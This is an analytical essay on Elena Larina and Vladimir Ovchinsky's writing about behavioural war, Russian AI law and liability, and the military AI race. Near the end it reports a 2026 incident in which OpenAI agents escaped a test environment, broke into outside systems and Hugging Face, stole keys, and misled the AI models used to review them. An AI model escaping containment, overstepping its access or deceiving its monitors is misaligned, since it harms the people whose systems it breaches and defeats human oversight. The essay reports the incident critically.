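# Elena Larina on artificial intelligence, ethics, law and future war

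## Larina, Ovchinsky and their books on cyber conflict and future war

Elena Larina is a Russian analyst who writes about cyber conflict, future war and artificial intelligence. Her field is competitive intelligence, the lawful collection and analysis of open information about rivals and markets, usually for companies. She has written most of her work on these subjects with Vladimir Ovchinsky, a criminologist and police general. In the mid-2010s they argued that the United States was building a weapon to steer the behaviour of whole populations, and that war and peace were ceasing to be separate conditions.

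In 2015 Larina was general director of Personalinvest, a Moscow company. Ovchinsky was born in Moscow in 1955 and graduated from the Interior Ministry's academy in Omsk in 1976. He served ten years in the Moscow region police, then worked at the ministry's research institute. He was an assistant to the interior minister from 1995 to 1997 and ran Interpol's Russian bureau for the next two years. He then worked as a journalist at *Moskovskiye Novosti*, was a vice-president of the SUAL Group and advised the chairman of the Constitutional Court for seven years. By 2015 he was an adviser to the interior minister.

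Ovchinsky also belongs to the Izborsky Club, a nationalist-conservative group of experts that the writer Alexander Prokhanov founded in 2012 and leads. Ovchinsky writes regularly for *Zavtra*, a nationalist newspaper and website that Prokhanov also founded. These affiliations are not evidence that Larina shares them.

The earliest of their joint books considered here, *Cyberwars of the 21st Century* (*Кибервойны XXI века*), probably came out in 2014, with a subtitle about the American leaker Edward Snowden. *Mirovoyna: All Against All* (*Мировойна: все против всех*) followed in 2015, and a book on the ethics and law of artificial intelligence in 2019. They also contributed an eight-page paper to a May 2015 conference at MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university. *Новая военная стратегия США и поведенческие войны* ("The New US Military Strategy and Behavioral Wars") (Larina and Ovchinsky,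 2015) sets out a theory about Snowden and a theory about war without peace.

### Snowden and the programme he did not reveal

Snowden was a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, and in 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents. Larina and Ovchinsky accept that he wanted to expose illegal surveillance, but they doubt that he exposed what mattered most. They write that specialists already knew the outline of nearly everything he revealed, and that the documents confirmed their guesses and added programme names and budgets. The scandal was about wiretaps on citizens and allied leaders, the monitoring of financial transactions, and cyberweapons. They say Snowden's material contains nothing about the control of group and mass behaviour in other countries.

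They infer from that gap that the NSA used the leak, once it had happened, as a standard cover operation. While the world argued about wiretaps, they say, the agency went on with its main task, learning to manage populations abroad. They do not allege that Snowden was a plant, so the claim is milder than it may sound. They raise the obvious objection themselves, which is that the programme may be a conspiracy theory if the files hold no trace of it. They reply with a lot of circumstantial evidence, and their case depends on it.

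They begin with the NSA's data centre in Utah. They write that it can hold one yottabyte and that yearly internet traffic is approaching one zettabyte, so the centre has room for fifteen years of the world's traffic. But a yottabyte is a thousand zettabytes, so at that rate the centre would hold a thousand years of traffic. Fifteen years would be right only if traffic grew by about half every year, an assumption they never mention. The claimed capacity is even less credible than the calculation. A yottabyte would fill a hundred billion ten-terabyte hard drives, which were about the largest on sale in 2015. That is more than thirteen drives for every person then alive. Without that capacity, their inference about the centre's purpose also fails. They reason that the NSA must want it for mining very large sets of data, because espionage and codebreaking could never need so much storage.

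Larina and Ovchinsky next describe a network of supercomputers that American agencies have shared since 1994. British machines joined it in the early 2000s, and by their account US Cyber Command has run it since 2014. They estimate its power at half to two thirds of the combined power of the world's 500 ranked supercomputers. In the same passage they concede that data on the network cannot be found and that the estimate comes from "indirect calculations", which they do not show.

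Larina and Ovchinsky are better at reading research grants. They noticed that DARPA and IARPA, the research agencies of the American military and intelligence services, were paying for prediction software built on neural computing, pattern recognition and deep learning, while the trade literature on big data still described ordinary statistics. They put the spending at several hundred million dollars over four years. For 2015, they judged well where the technology was going. But the grants are weak evidence of a secret, because Google and Facebook had research groups working on deep learning by then and published much of what they found.

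Larina and Ovchinsky distinguish personal data, which identify a named individual, from the big data that interest them, which are anonymous because the patterns in them are statistical. Many people missed this distinction in the Snowden affair, when the internet companies protested only about personal data. Larina and Ovchinsky claim that the US government can demand big data without a court order from any American company, and from any foreign company whose shares trade in New York, which can be delisted if it refuses. They name no statute. They also give no source for the "Federal Data Service", an agency that they say gathers records on Americans from every federal department and from banks, insurers and airlines. Their claims about commercial data brokers are better supported. Citing Marc Goodman's book *Future Crimes*, they report that one broker, Acxiom, held data on 700 million people,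 with about 150 characteristics in most of the profiles.

Finally, they write that over about eighteen months, think tanks such as the Santa Fe Institute held meetings of big-data researchers, advertisers, intelligence officials and members of the British and American "nudge" programmes, which make small changes to how choices are presented to influence what people choose. They name as regulars Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who wrote *Nudge*, and Alex Pentland, a data scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They quote a passage from Pentland's *Social Physics* that ends with the hope of predicting and managing markets and revolutions. The quotation shows that a well-connected scientist had this ambition, but not that any government had the means to achieve it. The meetings are also poor evidence of what the officials did afterwards.

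The evidence supports only the conclusion that American agencies collected enormous amounts of data and paid for better ways to analyse them. Larina and Ovchinsky begin by offering "some suppositions", but a few pages later they find it "quite obvious" that the facts together show the final stage in building a system to control behaviour in foreign states on behalf of a supranational financial elite. They present nothing in between that explains their greater confidence, and they describe no operation in which such a system changed what people did.

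The premise about the files was also mistaken. In February 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published slides from Snowden's collection about a unit of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, that trained staff to use deception and social psychology against people and groups online. This damages the cover theory, since the leak exposed the kind of work it supposedly helped to hide. But the slides also give Larina and Ovchinsky an example, missing from their own five groups of facts, of a Western agency trying to influence groups by psychological means, though on a far smaller scale than a nation.

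Late in the article, they cite a "widespread view" that leading American media and popular bloggers have an unspoken recommendation to discredit anything published about behavioural war, either by calling it conspiracy theory or by arguing that it is technically impossible. This claim makes the theory very hard to test, because a reader who accepts it can count both missing documents and critics' rebuttals as evidence for the theory.

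Others have also used the word "cover" about Snowden, but in reference to the Russian government. The Federation of American Scientists observed in a discussion of the book *The Red Web* that Russia could exploit the disclosures to justify "digital sovereignty", because they dealt only with American and allied surveillance. According to the book, this meant bringing Facebook, Twitter and Google's services under Russian law and giving Russia's security services access to them. Larina and Ovchinsky's remedy would be compatible with digital sovereignty, though they do not use the phrase. They want Russia to adopt technically demanding countermeasures and new laws at the state level in a very short time, but they do not say what the laws should contain.

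### How a behavioural weapon would work

Larina and Ovchinsky began looking for a hidden weapon after a remark by Ashton Carter, who became US defence secretary in February 2015. Carter told technology executives and investors that he wanted a system of weapons that no other country could copy or use. By their account, he then refused to describe it to the press, saying that its nature did not allow wide discussion. They guessed that he meant behavioural weapons.

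The psychology behind the guess is mostly conventional. Beliefs and values explain only part of what people do. To save effort, people rely on habits and stereotypes for much of the day, and these affect even decisions that seem to call for careful thought. The internet has become a huge archive of behaviour. An attacker with enough computing power could search it for habits, detach a habit from the situation that produced it, and use it for another purpose. Algorithms are therefore the main part of the weapon, and this theory of future war does not include robots.

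Larina and Ovchinsky don't explain how prediction would lead to control. A government that wants more organ donors can change the default on a form because it owns the form. A foreign intelligence service owns no such form in the country it is attacking, so it would have to work through a social network, an advertiser or some other channel that people there already use. Larina and Ovchinsky mention "physical, orientational and other technologies" but never identify the channel. They explain why someone might want such a weapon better than they explain how anyone would use it.

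Larina and Ovchinsky do insist that behavioural war differs in principle from information war, because human activity involves more than processing information. As evidence they cite a Soviet experiment in teaching deaf-blind children, which they associate with Evald Ilyenkov (a philosopher, though they call him a psychologist). The experiment does little to show that behavioural weapons are a separate class, though it may well be relevant to how people learn. Russian scholars were still asking a very similar question eight years later, when Medushevsky (2023), in *Когнитивная война* ("Cognitive War"), asked whether cognitive war is a new type of war or only a variety of hybrid war, which mixes informational, economic and political pressure with conventional fighting. On the evidence that Larina and Ovchinsky offer, behavioural war looks like a variety of an existing type.

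If the weapon did exist, it would be unusually hard to deter. Shakirov (2020), in *Кто придёт с кибермечом* ("Who Comes with a Cyber-Sword"), found that states cannot simply apply Cold War deterrence to cyberspace. One well-known difficulty is attribution, since a threat to retaliate is empty if the victim cannot tell who attacked. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, considers that difficulty exaggerated. One reason to agree, in the case of coercion, is that a state seeking a concession has to let its victim know what it wants. That reasoning would not apply to the weapon Larina and Ovchinsky imagine, because its user makes no demand and its targets do not notice that anyone is guiding them. But for the same reason, an analyst could not tell a successful attack from an ordinary change of public mood, and Larina and Ovchinsky propose no test to distinguish them.

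### "Mirovoyna" and the end of peace

The Russian word *mir* means both "world" and "peace", and *voyna* means "war". *Mirovoyna* therefore sounds like both *mirovaya voyna*, "world war", and a blend of peace and war. In the article, Larina and Ovchinsky pair it with the reverse compound, *voynomir*. They argue that the United States is leading the world into a permanent mix of war and peace, while its officials speak of "conflicts" or "hard confrontation" instead of "war".

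Larina and Ovchinsky edited *Mirovoyna*, which, according to its subtitle, covers the newest concepts of "Anglo-Saxon" military thought. They cite it when they quote the US National Security Strategy of 2015 or refer to the US Army's operating concept *Win in a Complex World 2020–2040*, which suggests that it presents American documents to Russian readers. A reader who follows the citation therefore finds another of their own publications rather than the American text.

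They extract an American doctrine of five battlefields and seven spheres of confrontation from these documents and Carter's speeches. The battlefields are land, water, air, space and the electromagnetic environment, usually called cyberspace. The spheres are conventional combat, foreign policy, influence on another country's domestic politics, financial and economic conflict, information war, behavioural war and technological rivalry. Under this doctrine, America's allies and clients would do most of the conventional fighting. The United States would concentrate mainly on unconventional means that could do at least as much damage as traditional ones, and also on new generations of nuclear and other highly destructive weapons as a last resort.

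The five battlefields are familiar from American military writing, but Larina and Ovchinsky give no reference for the seven spheres, and their inclusion of behavioural war contradicts what they write a few pages later. If American planners had openly adopted it as one of seven spheres in the Pentagon's public documents, Western publications on it would be easy to find. Yet the article describes such publications as practically impossible to find and the whole subject as taboo and secret. At least part of the list is probably their own arrangement of what they had read, presented as American doctrine.

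Larina and Ovchinsky argue that technological rivalry, information conflict, behavioural war and subversion inside a country should all legally count as war, though they grant that this would need work in international law. They cite a report by V. Kovalev, S. Malkov and G. Malinetsky that defines war as a way of conducting conflict with no limits on its scale, tools or methods, and they think their new kinds of confrontation fit this definition completely. But a covert campaign to shift another country's habits fits it awkwardly, since such a campaign is deliberately limited to avoid open fighting. The definition would also exclude many conflicts that everyone calls wars, including any in which a nuclear power does not use its nuclear weapons. The choice of word matters because governments claim rights in war, above all the right to answer with force, that they do not claim against a rival's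 advertising or software industry.

Larina and Ovchinsky conclude that the 2015 Strategy officially names Russia, for the first time, as the West's chief enemy. They base this on a passage in which the White House lists recent achievements of American leadership. In their Russian version, the United States has organised international efforts to punish Russia and counter its aggression, to weaken and finally destroy the Islamic State group, to stamp out the Ebola virus, to stop the spread of nuclear materials and to cut carbon emissions.

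The passage comes from a genuine Western document and is hostile to Russia, but it does not rank threats. It puts Russia first in a list that ends with carbon emissions, and the words "chief enemy" are Larina and Ovchinsky's own. They also maintain that the West already treated Russia as the chief enemy before the active phase of the Ukrainian crisis. The only evidence they quote is from a 2015 strategy, written a year after Russia annexed Crimea, and it concerns a response to Russian aggression, so it cannot show what the West had decided before the crisis.

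Another quotation from the same document does support them. The White House wrote that a successful security strategy must start from an undeniable truth, that America must lead. The United States did openly intend to stay the leading power, and a Russian analyst was entitled to take that seriously. But "worldwide diktat", the phrase that opens the article's account of these documents, is the analysts' own. They also blur the line between quotation and commentary when they cite Chuck Hagel, Carter's predecessor, on the Defense Innovation Initiative, a programme to keep the American technological lead. They open a quotation mark when they introduce his speech of November 2014 and close it only at the end of the next paragraph, after three sentences that read like their own commentary on why Washington adopted the programme. A reader cannot be sure whether Hagel or the analysts spoke of paralysing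 or destroying whoever poses a threat.

Even an accurately quoted plan proves less about intention than Larina and Ovchinsky suppose. Armies write concepts for 2040 to prepare for wars they hope to avoid, and also to win funding from legislatures. Their best available reply is that a defender cannot wait for proof of intention. Intentions can change in a week, while a data centre or a new class of weapon takes years to build, so a cautious planner watches what a rival can do and treats its published plans as sincere. Studying a rival through its public documents is a legitimate method, and Western researchers study Russia in the same way. In *Šiuolaikinės karybos diskursas Rusijos karinėje mintyje* ("The Discourse of Modern Warfare in Russian Military Thought"), a study from Lithuania's military academy, Revaitis (2018) pieces together the Russian idea of modern war from the public texts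 and speeches of Russian officers, experts and analysts.

This is a good argument for paying attention. It would have justified a warning that the United States might one day be able to influence foreign populations through data, but not an announcement that the system was nearly complete. The argument applies to Russia too. In 2015 an adviser to Russia's interior minister put his name to a paper, in the proceedings of a conference at the foreign ministry's university, that urged classing information conflict and technological rivalry as war. An American analyst who followed Larina and Ovchinsky's rule would have to read that as a sign of what Russia intended.

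## The 2019 book on the ethics and law of artificial intelligence

Larina and Ovchinsky published *Artificial Intelligence: Ethics and Law* (*Искусственный интеллект. Этика и право*) in 2019. Only the title, authors and year are certain. The rest of this section therefore describes the questions that Russian writers on this subject faced at the time, with answers from other lawyers and from Russian law. Larina and Ovchinsky may have agreed or disagreed with any of these answers.

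A year earlier they had published *Artificial Intelligence. Big Data. Crime* (*Искусственный интеллект. Большие данные. Преступность*), which did reach academic readers. RANEPA, the state academy that trains Russian officials, lists it in an online bibliography on ethics and technology, along with *Nudge* and Ugo Pagallo's *The Laws of Robots*. The bibliography includes several works from 2019 but omits *Ethics and Law*. It also lists two 2018 books on regulating robots by A. V. Neznamov and V. V. Bakumenko, including a survey of rules around the world, so Russian lawyers already had books on the subject.

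### What counts as AI

In October 2019 Vladimir Putin approved a national AI strategy. It defines AI as a set of technologies that imitates human cognitive functions, including learning by itself and finding solutions without a preset algorithm, and achieves results at least comparable to those of human intellectual work.

The second half of that definition is awkward for a lawyer because it would exclude a driving program that performs much worse than a person, though a bad program is the one most likely to hurt somebody. The first half matters more for liability. If a system finds its own solutions, its maker can say that nobody chose the action that caused the harm.

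Laptev's *Artificial Intelligence and Liability for its Work* (2019) treats AI, intelligent systems and robots as categories of Russian law. Distinguishing programs from machines matters in practice because a court can seize a robot, and its owner is usually easy to find. A program can run in many places at once, and different companies may have written it, trained it and put it to use.

### Who answers for a self-driving car

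In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

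If the same crash had happened in Moscow, the victim's family would have had a fairly simple claim for compensation. Article 1079 of the Russian Civil Code treats a car as a "source of heightened danger". Whoever lawfully possesses the car must pay for the harm it does, even if they are not at fault, unless they prove that the harm was caused by force majeure or the victim's intent. The family would not need to explain why the software failed, so the rule works just as well when nobody is driving.

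The company that paid would find it harder to recover the money from the software supplier. It would have to show that the supplier was responsible for the failure, and a system that has learned from millions of examples may contain no single faulty line of code. Article 1095 makes manufacturers liable for defective goods without proof of fault, but only if the buyer wanted the goods for consumer use. It could help someone hit by a defective private car, but not if a taxi company had bought the car for its fleet.

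The larger gap is in criminal law. Article 264 of the Criminal Code punishes the person driving when a traffic violation causes death or serious injury. An empty car has no driver, and Russia does not prosecute companies for crimes, so a prosecutor would have to find an engineer or manager whose own negligence caused the death. In the Tempe case, only the safety driver was held criminally responsible, and a commercial driverless taxi doesn't have one.

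Russia has since done more about compensation than about punishment. A 2024 law requires companies that test AI under special experimental regimes to insure their liability for harm to people and property. The insurance protects victims if the company goes bankrupt, but it does not help a court decide whether anyone committed a crime.

Laptev starts from the similar problem that people have less and less influence on production as programs take over the control of robots. He divides future legislation on the legal capacity of robots and AI into short-term, medium-term and long-term stages. This is more useful than what Larina and Ovchinsky offered in 2015, when they demanded urgent new laws without saying what the laws should contain. With Laptev's stages, a lawyer can keep the owner liable now and leave the status of much more independent machines for later. But such a scheme needs a test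 for moving from one stage to the next. Whether the owner can still foresee and prevent what the machine does would be a better test than the date alone.

### Should a machine be a legal person?

Legal personhood would let an AI system itself hold legal rights or duties. By 2019 the idea was taken seriously enough for parliaments to discuss it. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Around the same time the Russian technology investor Dmitry Grishin proposed a draft law that would have created a "robot-agent", which would have separate property, acquire rights and duties in its own name and pay its debts out of that property.

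The model for making a robot a legal person is the company, which is a legal person though it has no mind. If the law lets a company own a bank account, it could let a robot own one, and injured people would know where to claim compensation. But compulsory insurance also gives them somewhere to claim, without creating a new kind of legal person. A robot-agent could also leave victims worse off, because an owner could put very little money into the robot's account, cause serious harm, and then tell the victims to sue the robot.

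The comparison between robots and companies fails on deterrence. A fine deters a company because shareholders lose money and managers lose their jobs. A fine on a robot changes somebody's behaviour only if its owner or maker bears the loss, and then it would be simpler to fine the owner or maker directly.

Russian opinion has not moved towards personhood for AI. Uvarkin (2026), in *Автономия лица и автономность систем искусственного интеллекта* ("The Autonomy of a Person and the Autonomy of AI Systems"), distinguishes the two kinds of autonomy in his title and argues that the law will not recognise "systems of algorithmic computation" as its subjects. Engineers call a car autonomous if it drives without help, while lawyers call a person autonomous if they can choose to obey a rule and answer for breaking it. The distinction is sound, because a car can have any degree of the first kind of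 autonomy and still lack the second.

### Crime by AI and crime with AI

Mosechkin (2019), in *Искусственный интеллект и уголовная ответственность* ("Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Liability"), examines whether AI could be the subject of a crime, meaning the offender. Under Article 19 of the Russian Criminal Code, only a sane human being who has reached the required age can be criminally liable. Lawmakers would therefore have to extend criminal liability to software, which they have never done even for companies. It is also hard to see what the punishment would be. Deleting a program would stop it from doing more harm, but an owner or a safety regulator can do that without a trial.

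Crime that people commit with AI is the more pressing problem and, in theory, the easier one. A man who clones a voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings commits fraud under existing law. The software makes him harder to identify and lets him target thousands of people, so the police need better tools more than a new theory of guilt. The government has begun to treat deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people) this way. Kapranov (2026), in *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке искусственного интеллекта* ("The State Duma Has Passed a Law in Support of Artificial Intelligence"), quotes the deputy prime minister who oversaw that year's AI law as saying work had begun on measures against deepfake fraud.

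### Surveillance and autonomous weapons

In 2015 Larina and Ovchinsky worried about what American agencies could do with data on whole populations. Russian agencies were collecting such data too. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police used facial recognition to identify him and then to find and arrest him, and a court fined him for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, but Russia had already stopped carrying out the court's judgments.

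Russian scholars did study the state's own use of AI. *Applied Problems of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Implementation in Russia* (Gasparyan and Styrin, 2020) examines the ethical problems of AI in education, healthcare, housing and utilities, and the courts. Scoring citizens would do the most damage in these areas, because a person cannot choose another court the way they can refuse a shop's loyalty card. At a minimum, anyone whom an official scores should be able to see the score and the reasons for it, and to appeal to a person who can change it. Those rights would do little to protect someone like Glukhin from the police, because the software identified him correctly.

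Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, raise the same problem as the empty car, in a worse form. Evseev (2025), in *«Прекрасное далеко»?* ("A Beautiful Far-Away?"), analyses the main approaches to deciding who is responsible when someone uses such weapons unlawfully. A commander who sends one into a crowded market to kill civilians is guilty in the ordinary way. The case is harder when a commander sends a properly tested weapon against a tank column and it attacks a bus. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, which the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer may all lack. A state can still owe compensation for the bus. To hold a person criminally responsible as well, the law would have to require a named officer to approve the targets, area and duration of each attack, and make reckless approval a crime.

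### What Russia has settled since

The Russian AI ethics code of 2021 gives the clearest answer on responsibility. Under the code, a human being or a company must always answer for the consequences of an AI system's work, and developers should not delegate moral choices to the system. But the code is voluntary and covers only civilian AI. The discussion continued after the code, and *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (Neznamov, 2024), a collective work, covers 42 ethical issues, including responsibility for the use of AI.

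The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a general AI law on 8 July 2026. It still needed the approval of the upper house and the president's signature, and most of it was due to take effect that September. In *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* ("Law on the Development of AI Technologies in Russia Passed"), the State Duma (2026) described it as a framework law for which the government would write detailed rules. The law adds a basic definition of AI to Russian legislation and creates the categories of "sovereign" and "national" models, whose developers must process data in Russia and can receive state support. It settles very little about liability, and Kulikov and Kapranov (2026) reported in *Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте* ("The State Duma Has Passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence") that the question of who will be responsible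 for what robots do was left for later.

Lawmakers were more specific about values. According to the Russian technology site linux.org.ru, in *Госдума России приняла закон* ("Russia's State Duma Has Passed a Law", 2026), Article 6 of the law requires sovereign and national models to pass a check for compliance with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". An inspector would have to question the model and judge its replies, because reading its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, would not reveal its values. The result would depend heavily on who chose the questions.

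## The military AI race and the response to Larina in Russia

A short, unfinished search found no article by Larina on the military AI race, in *Zavtra*, for the Izborsky Club or anywhere else. It is unclear whether she thinks the United States or China is ahead and why, or what she wants Russia to do. The closest substitute is the 2015 paper she signed with Ovchinsky, which described a future American way of war that later events have partly tested. Ovchinsky has kept writing about AI under his own name, and Russian officials and scholars have said a lot about its military uses.

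### Why Russian officials want to lead

In September 2017 Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Russian defence ministry officials argued in 2021 that every leading country, above all the United States, saw AI as a "means of achieving global domination", according to *Russian military debates AI development and use*, a paper from the Irish security think tank Azure Forum. The officials concluded that Russia had to take a leading position to stay safe.

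Larina and Ovchinsky had reasoned similarly about American military plans. Each side can use the argument against the other, so the race can go on even if neither wants to dominate anyone. The Azure Forum also found that a belief that Russian society is vulnerable to Western influence adds to the pressure to build up capabilities. The 2015 paper was based on the same fear, so it was at least close to official thinking.

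Officials have since been more specific about how they expect AI to change fighting. The Moscow Times (2026), in *В Госдуме призвали готовиться к следующей войне с использованием ИИ* ("A Call in the State Duma to Prepare for the Next War, with AI"), quoted Alexander Sidyakin, who chairs the Duma's committee on digital development. He expects Russia's next war to be an AI war in which human participation "will be minimal". The war in Ukraine is a reason to doubt that so few people will be needed. Drones now do much of the killing there, but both armies have still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers to hold ground.

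Putin sounded more worried in November 2026. As Life.ru (2026) reported in *Путин: ИИ может стать мощным орудием причинения вреда, в том числе на войне* ("Putin: AI Could Become a Powerful Instrument of Harm, Including in War"), he told an AI conference that the technology could become a powerful means of inflicting military damage as it develops. That belief gives a leader reason both to restrict such weapons and to get them first, and Russia's votes suggest that the second reason has counted for more. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further talks on autonomous weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

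### Where Russia stands

T-invariant (2025), an independent Russian science outlet, argued in *"Sovereign" Means Military* that military uses come first in Russia's "sovereign" AI, meaning AI developed and controlled inside the country. Its journalists found that Russia was behind in large language models and in exascale computers, which perform at least a billion billion calculations per second. They also reported that Russian forces were already using AI to guide attack drones, refine drone swarm tactics and overhaul logistics, and that Russian cryptographers were working more on cyberattacks than on protecting data.

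Russia is far behind the United States in computing. Frontier, an American government supercomputer, passed the exascale mark in 2022. The fastest Russian machine on the November 2021 list of the world's 500 top supercomputers, Yandex's Chervonenkis, had about a fiftieth of that speed. The list is an imperfect guide because owners enter their machines voluntarily and many companies don't. But chips are a deeper problem for Russia. Training a leading language model takes thousands of specialised processors that Russian factories cannot make, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped producing Russian-designed processors after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

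Russian companies can avoid some of the cost by starting from a foreign model. T-Bank built its T-Pro 2.0 on Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. This approach is sensible, but it makes the Russian company dependent on Alibaba's willingness to keep publishing its models, which is a poor basis for sovereignty.

An attack drone needs much less computing power than a chatbot. Defenders usually try to stop one by jamming the radio link to its operator or the satellite signal it navigates by. With optical navigation, the drone's camera photographs the ground and a small onboard computer compares the pictures with stored images to find its position. In the final approach, similar software can keep the drone on target even after jamming has cut the link. Running this software doesn't require a supercomputer, though training it may, and Russia has had years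 of combat in which to collect video and learn what fails.

The drones still depend on foreign parts. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Its computer was Chinese and used a processor from the American company Nvidia. Russia has also beaten jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail a thin optical cable. The cable limits their range and can snag, but it leaves no radio signal to jam. Some of Russia's success in drone warfare is therefore due to these cables rather than to AI.

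Who leads the military AI race depends heavily on the measure. The United States is first in computing power and language models, China is second, and Russia is far behind both. Only Ukraine has experience comparable to Russia's in using cheap drones in a large war. This lead in experience is easier to lose than a lead in computing, since a rival can buy similar drones and hire people who have fought with them, while a chip industry takes decades to build.

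Andrey Zubarev, an economist, is more concerned about systems that help commanders make decisions than about drones, which he does not see as the main danger. He says in *Sovereignty in military AI depends on control over computing infrastructure*, comments published by the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow economic research centre, that AI has moved beyond assisting with intelligence and planning and now determines which options reach the command. He also considers the technology too fragmented and unreliable to count as full military infrastructure.

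Those two judgements together are alarming. A general may formally choose among three plans without ever knowing that a program has already rejected a fourth. If the program runs on another country's chips or cloud service, that country might be able to cut it off in a war. Russia's weakness in computing therefore matters to its army, even if the country can build all the drones it wants.

### The 2015 paper and the war in Iran

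In 2015 Larina and Ovchinsky guessed that the weapon Ashton Carter would not describe to the press was a way to steer whole populations. Part of what the Pentagon was working on became public soon afterwards. Carter's deputy, Robert Work, had been promoting AI and cooperation between people and machines as the way to keep America's military lead. In April 2017 he set up Project Maven to find objects such as vehicles and buildings in drone video, which had been overwhelming human analysts. Google worked on it until its employees protested in 2018, and the data-analysis company Palantir later became the main contractor. Maven grew into a system that combines imagery with other intelligence and suggests targets to military staff.

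This gives a much simpler explanation of the research grants that Larina and Ovchinsky had noticed, since Maven needed both pattern recognition and deep learning, though it does not prove that no secret behavioural weapon existed. They had identified the right technology but expected the Americans to use it to search for habits in a population, rather than for trucks in a video.

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, American forces did a great deal of conventional bombing themselves, and AI made that bombing faster. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026, in "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI", that Maven had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. This American role does not fit the doctrine that Larina and Ovchinsky had described, in which allies and clients would do most of the conventional fighting.

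Ukraine fits the 2015 description better. The United States supplied weapons and intelligence, Ukrainians did the fighting, and Western governments imposed financial sanctions on Russia. Larina and Ovchinsky deserve some credit for the forecast, but it is less impressive because arming allies and sanctioning enemies had been ordinary American policy for decades, including in Afghanistan in the 1980s.

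The Iran war also supports Zubarev's worry about decision systems. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. *Newsweek* described press reports, based on accounts from American officials, that attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the officials are right, this happened without an autonomous weapon. People approved the target, but they were approving one target every 90 seconds, which left little time to check the age of a photograph.

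### What Ovchinsky wrote alone in 2026

Ovchinsky wrote his recent articles for *Zavtra* without Larina, so they don't show what she thinks. In *ИИ стал умнее людей?* ("Has AI Become Smarter than People?"), which appeared on the website under "Translations" on 9 September, Ovchinsky (2026) largely retells two American newspaper articles from six days earlier. The first, from the *Washington Post*, is about OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who considers the company's new Astra model to be artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than people.

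The second, from the *New York Times*, is about OpenAI's failure to control its systems. In July 2026 the company disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from an isolated test environment. They broke into outside systems over two months and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. They also got into a group of computers inside OpenAI and took secret keys, which exposed some of the company's internal data on the internet.

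OpenAI let three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigate, but only in its offices and only for the week of the attack on Hugging Face. They had six days to read more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, so they used AI models to help. The rogue agents' justifications often misled these models, which Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called very gullible. This should worry anyone who hopes to use one AI system to supervise another, whether in an army or a company.

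The story contrasts with the 2015 paper's theory of a secret American system of control. Eleven years after that paper, Ovchinsky was passing on an account of a leading American company that could not control its own software, and much of the evidence came from a public 91-page report. Such an incident also poses a military danger that the earlier theory did not allow for. If an escaped agent broke into another country's military network, the victim might reasonably assume that a government had ordered it.

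The article of 28 October, *ИИ с думой о будущем* ("AI with the Future in Mind"), is even closer to a translation. Ovchinsky follows an essay by the American journalist Linda Kinstler, published in the *New York Times* two days before. He keeps her first person when he writes that the historian Nils Gilman "told me" that people had felt their possibilities shrinking. Ovchinsky names Kinstler and her newspaper at the start, so he is not passing off her work as his own, but a reader who quoted the article as his view of AI would be attributing her words to him.

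Kinstler writes more about political power than military technology. She argues that technology companies now compete less for customers or computing power than for the right to predict the future. Mark Zuckerberg promises freedom if Meta is in charge, and Sam Altman of OpenAI tells the UN Security Council that people may either share in the future or lose control of it. Both men treat a world full of AI as already settled. Kinstler compares this with the Cold War, when Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation developed scenario planning to help the US Air Force prepare for nuclear war. Forecasting calmed people's fears but also narrowed the range of futures they thought they could choose.

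Her criticism also applies to writers on future war, including Larina and Ovchinsky, who in 2015 demanded urgent new laws on the basis of their own claim to know the future.

The 2015 paper and Ovchinsky's recent articles both depend heavily on American material. The paper builds its own theory from that material, which makes it more original than the articles but less reliable. In 2026 Ovchinsky mostly repeats American journalists' arguments, so the articles tell us much less about him. One conference paper is too little evidence to say how he and Larina wrote their books.

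### Citations and the wider debate

The search found no review of Larina's work and no substantial criticism of it. This is weak evidence that none exists, since Russian journals are often hard to find online. The one clear sign of academic interest is the RANEPA bibliography that lists her 2018 book with Ovchinsky. The listing shows that somebody thought the book relevant, but not that anyone accepted or discussed its arguments. It is also unclear whether foreign specialists cite her. The obvious places to look are Zysk's *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023), on defence AI in Russia, and Puranen and Kukkola's *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (2025), which compares Chinese and Russian writing on AI and military power.

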